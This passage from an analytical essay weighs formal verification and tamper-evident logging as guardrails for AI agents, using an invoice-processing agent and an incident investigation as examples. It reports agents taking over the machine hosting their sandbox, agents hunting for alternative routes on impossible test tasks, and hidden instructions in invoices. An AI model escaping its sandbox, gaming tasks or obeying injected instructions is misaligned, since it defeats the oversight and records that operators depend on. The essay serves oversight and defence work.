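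The strongest support for OPAQUE's claim comes from the investigation afterwards. Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI for their data and received a more complete set of transcripts only after pointing out gaps. Some of the activity was still missing. They appreciated OpenAI's openness, but another company might be less forthcoming. If a gateway had linked its log entries with hashes and published the latest hash each day, outside investigators could have checked whether they had received the whole log. Attested hardware would also have made the log harder to forge, even for agents that had taken over the machine hosting their sandbox, as two did in July.

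OPAQUE is right that ordinary policies and settings leave a gap in the evidence. The incident is a good argument for better records, but it doesn't show that they would have prevented the harm.

### Where the comparison with verified software is weak

The invoice firm's three rules are ordinary code with a precise specification, so experience with verified software applies to them fairly directly. That experience is a less reliable guide to the rest of the system.

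No one has a full specification for "contains hidden instructions". In CompCert, the proof removed errors from the verified core, and the remaining bugs were mostly around it. A guardrail built on a learned classifier has no such core, so we should expect errors in the classifier as well as around it. Dongol avoids specifying the model by assuming that it obeys any instruction the attacker chooses. This makes proofs possible, but they can only show what happens to the actions such a model requests, not whether a model will recognise a false invoice.

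The agent's inputs are also open-ended. An invoice can contain anything, whereas a compiler reads programs in a language with a written standard. The agent's tools change too. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to create a security gap, and recommends continually testing whether protections still hold. A proof about the invoice agent could go out of date when someone connects the agent to a new accounting system.

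Unlike ordinary software, an agent may also search for gaps. CompCert's bugs lay dormant until someone happened to trigger them, but OpenAI's agents kept looking for other routes when their tasks seemed impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A persistent agent could find in days a gap that ordinary software might not reach for years, so the low bug counts in verified software may make small gaps look safer than they are.

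The person producing the proof may also be an adversary, unlike CompCert's developers. How much this matters depends on who runs the invoice agent. If the building firm runs it, the firm would be deceiving itself by faking a proof, so missing rules or unseen routes are probably the greater risk. If another company sells the agent as a service, it might skip slow checks to save money. The building firm would then have to worry much more about leaked signing keys and flaws in proof systems, though no public agent incident has yet involved either.
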